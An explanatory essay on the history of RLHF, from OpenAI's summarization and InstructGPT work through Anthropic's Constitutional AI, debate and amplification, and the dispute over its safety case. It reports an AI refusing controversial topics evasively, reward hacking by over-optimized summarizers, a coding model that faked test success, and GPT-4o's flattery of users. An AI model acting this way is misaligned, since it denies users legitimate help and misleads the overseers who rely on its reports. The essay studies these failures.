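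Reddit users' TL;DRs are also fairly easy to beat. Labelers gave them a perfect score only 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't compare RLHF with spending the same money on excellent human-written summaries and training a model to imitate them, a test they said would have cost too much. The experiment shows that RLHF with careful labelers beats imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the labelers' care.

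### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a policy is trained too hard against a reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first. Then labelers liked them less and less while the predicted reward kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

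One Reddit user asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. The same policy used nearly the same words to describe a landlord who hadn't fixed a fridge. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

The reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, covering a narrow range of summaries, and it learned biases from them, such as giving longer summaries higher scores. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary also raised its score from a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model about two-thirds of the time, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. More than half of the training posts came from a relationship forum, where people usually do ask for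 advice. The pleas for help in the over-optimized summaries may be an exaggerated form of this bias.

The Atari researchers had seen something similar in 2018 when they trained new policies against frozen reward models. The 2020 experiment added a curve that peaked between too little training and too much. The two final models had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their starting points, while the policy that produced the gymnastics summary was at 250. The reward model's scores don't show where the peak is, so finding it requires new human judgments.

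Stiennon and colleagues found that older automatic measures have the same problem. Optimizing for ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, stopped improving summaries sooner, and at a lower quality, than optimizing for their reward models did. They tested this without RL, by drawing many summaries from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. With a learned reward model, this procedure gave summaries about as good as RL's at the same average reward, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the reward model.

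### The safety case in each paper

Ziegler and colleagues gave practical reasons for their work and also a safety reason, which was that proposals for supervising very capable AI depend on people and machines exchanging complicated ideas in ordinary language. In amplification, one such proposal, a person judges an AI's answer with the help of its answers to smaller questions. In debate, another, two AI systems argue and a person decides which one made the most true and useful points. Amodei co-wrote the 2018 papers on both methods, "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" and "AI safety via debate". Ziegler and colleagues called training on direct human preferences a step toward such methods.

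Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the 2019 paper, doubted that direct feedback would be enough. His slides for an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), include a graph in which the reward people predict diverges from the actual reward once AI passes human level. He proposed that AI systems help supervise other AI systems.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about AI systems that don't do what people want. A summarizer that makes things up does little harm and is easy to catch, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. This is a reason to start work on the problem early, and the over-optimization curve is a useful warning for anyone who trains such systems. But their main fix worked because the researchers could read a Reddit post, decide which summary was better,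 and train labelers to agree with them. They couldn't do this for tasks that they were unable to judge themselves. They recognized this limit and said they were particularly interested in future work on tasks that people can't easily evaluate.

### Who led the work

Christiano says he tried the method on language models in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, a co-author of both later papers. They used an older kind of network, and the results weren't promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. Irving joined OpenAI around then and, by Christiano's account, was more convinced that language was the right place to work. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving later left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until, in Christiano's view, it seemed ready for products.

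A 2024 biographical note from the podcast Clearer Thinking also describes Irving as the former leader of OpenAI's Reflection team. Irving's slides list Reflection as one of four groups working on safety, whose job was to learn what people want by asking them questions. In the conference version of the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues thanked Irving for guidance on earlier stages of the project.

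Amodei is sixth of the eight authors on the 2019 paper, which marks Ziegler and Stiennon as equal contributors. He is eighth of nine on the 2020 paper. Every name on that paper except Amodei's and Radford's has an asterisk, which leads to a note that begins "This was a joint project of the OpenAI Reflection team" and identifies Christiano as its leader.

The asterisk probably marks the members of the team, with Amodei and Radford contributing from outside it. If so, Amodei is unlikely to have run the project or done much of the daily work, but he may have advised the team, secured people and computing for it, or shaped its goals. The note doesn't explain what either man did to become an author. Both had worked on the language models that the project built on, which might be the reason. Radford had also helped with the 2017 prototype, so someone without an asterisk could still have had a part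 in the wider effort.

Some evidence suggests that Amodei was involved in the thinking. Irving told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he and Amodei had sketched a disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving thought that something would change once systems passed human level, and that no data from weaker systems could show which way it would go. This is one participant's memory, years later, of conversations about what such training could achieve, and it doesn't show who carried out the experiments.

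## How the method became RLHF, and the dispute over its safety case

After Amodei and Christiano left OpenAI around the end of 2020, Jan Leike took over Christiano's team, which continued to work on the method. Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers used it to build their own assistant at Anthropic.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a customer asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

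OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a range of requests, some from customers and some invented. GPT-3 first learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the rest of the training followed the 2020 summarization project. The new models, called InstructGPT, had to handle brainstorming, rewriting, answering questions and whatever else customers typed, rather than a single task.

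In the main result, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This check was useful because the people who judged the 2019 summaries had probably shared the habits of those who trained the model. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

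OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Christiano is one of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, for work he did before leaving OpenAI. Amodei is not an author, but he contributed to ChatGPT through the earlier research and GPT-3.

### Anthropic's assistant

With 30 co-authors, Amodei wrote Anthropic's first large study of the method, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model would learn to score such replies lower. The researchers retrained the assistant about once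 a week on new comparisons.

Bai and colleagues tested whether such training makes a model less capable. Small models scored lower on standard language tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when given no worked examples and equally well when given some. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to release a model without this training, since aligned models were likely to be "more user-friendly and deployable".

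The assistant also learned to evade questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. It often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The summarizer had likewise learned to copy whole sentences because its labelers rewarded them.

Anthropic's next method removed people from part of this process. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei also co-wrote, the human guidance on harm was a list of around ten principles and a few worked examples. One request in the paper is for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model first names an app that would do it. The researchers then ask it to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they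 ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. The model is trained on many such rewritten answers.

The second stage is RLHF, except that an AI model replaces people in judging harm. The model reads two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

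### When the name took hold

The 2017 paper used the term "human preferences". The phrase "RL from human feedback" appears the following year in Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018). *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* applies the phrase to a group of studies from TAMER in 2009 to the 2017 paper. By that usage, Amodei had helped to develop an existing kind of method, so the term "co-inventor" fits him only loosely.

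The name became standard in 2022. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), published that March, Amodei still referred to "the original RL from Human Preferences". The InstructGPT paper, published the same month, used the abbreviation RLHF and credited the 2017 and 2020 papers. Anthropic used the full name in a paper's title in April, and by December its researchers were calling RLHF "widely used".

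### A first step toward harder oversight

In 2016 and 2017, Amodei argued for practicing on weak systems. From 2018 he argued more specifically that human feedback was the first step toward supervising work that people can't judge unaided.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. For the easiest, such as sorting pictures, a person can do the task and a machine can copy the result. The 2017 method was for tasks like the backflip, which people can judge but not perform. For still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the judge to notice, so something else has to point them out.

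In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where someone should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge the last point raised, and doesn't need to have thought of passports. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers said that only experiments could show whether it is.

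They also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Let H be a judge that can only do quick checks, q a question and x an answer. Judging answers directly can settle questions of this form:

there is an x such that H accepts (q, x)

A debate can settle questions of this form:

there is an x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H accepts (q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The first form corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. With enough rounds, the second corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger. The argument assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, so Irving and colleagues called it an analogy.

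Their experiment was much simpler and used no human judges. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, which had to name the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the third program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

The evidence for amplification, the subject of the other 2018 paper, was equally preliminary. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself, so it can help with harder questions. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a fixed program in place of the person. The AI learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. They acknowledged that this didn't show whether people can split up real problems.

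RLHF was a practical first step because debate needs far more judgments than people have time to make, and Irving and colleagues planned to use a reward model like the one from 2017 for most of them. But the later steps came slowly. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the view in 2018 had been that "human feedback isn't quite going to work" and that debate and amplification would go further. Attempts at debate had then been limited by the models, which couldn't yet argue coherently enough for a person to judge them.

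Models have since become much better at arguing, and the human judge may now be the weaker part of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a model had to keep a debater's evidence and conclusion fixed while following a separate plan for the style. If style can change who wins under those conditions, a debate can reward persuasion over truth, as ordinary human feedback can.

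### Scaling as safety work

Amodei also argued that language models had to become larger before people could usefully give them feedback about values. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model "that humans can give feedback on" and that was strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, he said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it.

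The claim that this was "the whole reason" is hard to accept. Another founder immediately added that the scaling work was also meant to forecast AI progress, so that people would take the safety team seriously. By Hao's account, Amodei had come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, to gain a lead over less careful developers.

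The model sizes don't fit the explanation well either. RLHF greatly changed the behavior of the 2019 and 2020 models, the largest of which was less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3.

A weaker claim, that some safety research needs large models, has better evidence. Anthropic's 2022 study found that RLHF harmed small models on standard tests and helped large ones, so anyone who had studied only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Research on debate also needs models that can debate well. Amodei described scaling and safety to Patel as "two snakes that are coiled with each other". This need is a reason for safety researchers to have access to the largest models, but it doesn't show that they should build them first.

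### The limits of feedback, and written principles

Amodei has been fairly open about the flaws of human feedback. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he called it "a little bit opaque", because a model trained this way can explain an answer only as the average of what a thousand people preferred. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he said that RLHF produces what people prefer after briefly looking at several responses. These people often can't tell exactly what the model is doing, and their immediate preferences may differ from what they want in the long term.

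Amodei presents written principles as a partial remedy. Anyone can read them, which makes them easier to inspect than tens of thousands of comparisons that nobody can read and summarize. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that a company can take its list of principles to Congress and say that these are the principles behind its model. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he called Constitutional AI one of Anthropic's "core innovations" and wrote that the aim is a model that "almost always" follows its constitution.

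That constitution has grown to about 23,000 words over 84 pages in the version Anthropic published in January 2026, according to the UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*. People can still read and criticize it, which they can't do with a large set of comparisons, but it's harder to predict how a model will apply a document that long than a list of ten rules.

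Written principles make the goal visible, but they don't show that the model has adopted it. Training with them also leaves the judging to another AI. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this could work for very capable systems only if the supervising AI keeps pace with the one it supervises and stays aligned itself. They also warned that automating the decisions could obscure them.

Amodei proposes combining methods to address such weaknesses. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that if one method catches 90 percent of a model's bad behavior and a second, unrelated method also catches 90 percent, only 1 percent gets past both. This is true only if the methods fail independently. RLHF and Constitutional AI both train a policy against a learned reward model, so they probably share some failures. A method that examines the inside of the network, which Anthropic also works on, is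 a better candidate for the second method.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that RLHF did serious harm by making ChatGPT a success. He considers it roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He doubts someone else would soon have done the same, saying that of the laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own system for RLHF, and it employed many of the same people.

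Christiano has defended the research with arguments that are his own, not Amodei's. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, was easy to try, and reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He says training on well-written example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the models' progress anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thinks other developers were bound to adopt RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" is that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

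The InstructGPT results count somewhat against him on the first point. In 73 percent of paired comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a clear preference, but it doesn't show that the public would have ignored the weaker model. Google had already trained a conversational model, LaMDA, on human ratings without using RL.

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Amodei said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, were all working on training models with human preferences. This is only weak evidence that others would have invented the method independently, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI.

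Anthropic's conduct suggests that the decision to release a model mattered as much as the training method. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT came out and held it back for about six months, partly because it had doubts about setting off a race. In 2017 he had expected any speed-up in AI from his work to be minor, but by the time Anthropic held Claude back, he evidently thought a good chatbot could start a race.

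Christiano also defends RLHF by arguing that harder alignment work needs it first. Persuading researchers to work on the ways human feedback might fail is difficult if nobody has made it work, and testing predictions about those failures is difficult without a system to study. Debate and similar methods also use the same parts as RLHF. He adds that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on safety, and that each project needs an argument for how it addresses an important failure.

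By 2025 a harsher criticism was circulating in the effective altruism movement, which had supplied much of the early support for AI safety. Critics said the safety argument served to justify scaling. In their view, Amodei's group showed competitors which approach to follow by training GPT-2 and GPT-3 and publishing what it had learned about the benefits of size. Google's leaders did not commit to the same approach until after ChatGPT, which the critics said casts doubt on the idea that someone else was about to do it. They also argued that the safety gains were superficial, since customers and regulators would have forced any company to make its chatbot's behavior acceptable.

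That last point weakens the case against RLHF itself. If commercial pressure would have led every company to train its chatbots to behave, the early research on how to do so can't have changed the timing much. The charge is stronger against the scaling. Christiano's defense mostly concerns RLHF, so Amodei needs a separate argument that careful developers should build the largest models first. He argues that they can study the dangers early and set an example that others follow, which he calls a "race to the top". Other companies have adopted written principles, so the example has had some effect, but it is much harder to show that this outweighs the speed-up.

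### What human comparisons do now

The 2018 amplification paper distinguished tasks that a program can score from those that need a human judge. Developers now train on both. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, so RL on such tasks needs no labelers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model on both kinds of task. It used automatic checks to train reasoning and avoided a learned reward model at that stage because of reward hacking. It then used reward models based on human preferences to train for helpfulness and harmlessness in general conversation.

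Automatic checks can be hacked too, as the game's score was in the boat race. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model training on coding tasks had learned to end the program with a signal of success before all the tests had run.

AI feedback can evaluate some of what programs can't check. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic used its constitution together with RLHF, and that the constitution reduced the need for human comparisons and made each one more useful. As Bai and colleagues expected in 2022, human judgments remain most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express as a choice but hard to write down, such as whether a reply is helpful or tactful.

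People can also be flattered on those matters. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warned in 2018 that an AI trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it praised and agreed with users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in early tests seemed to like it.
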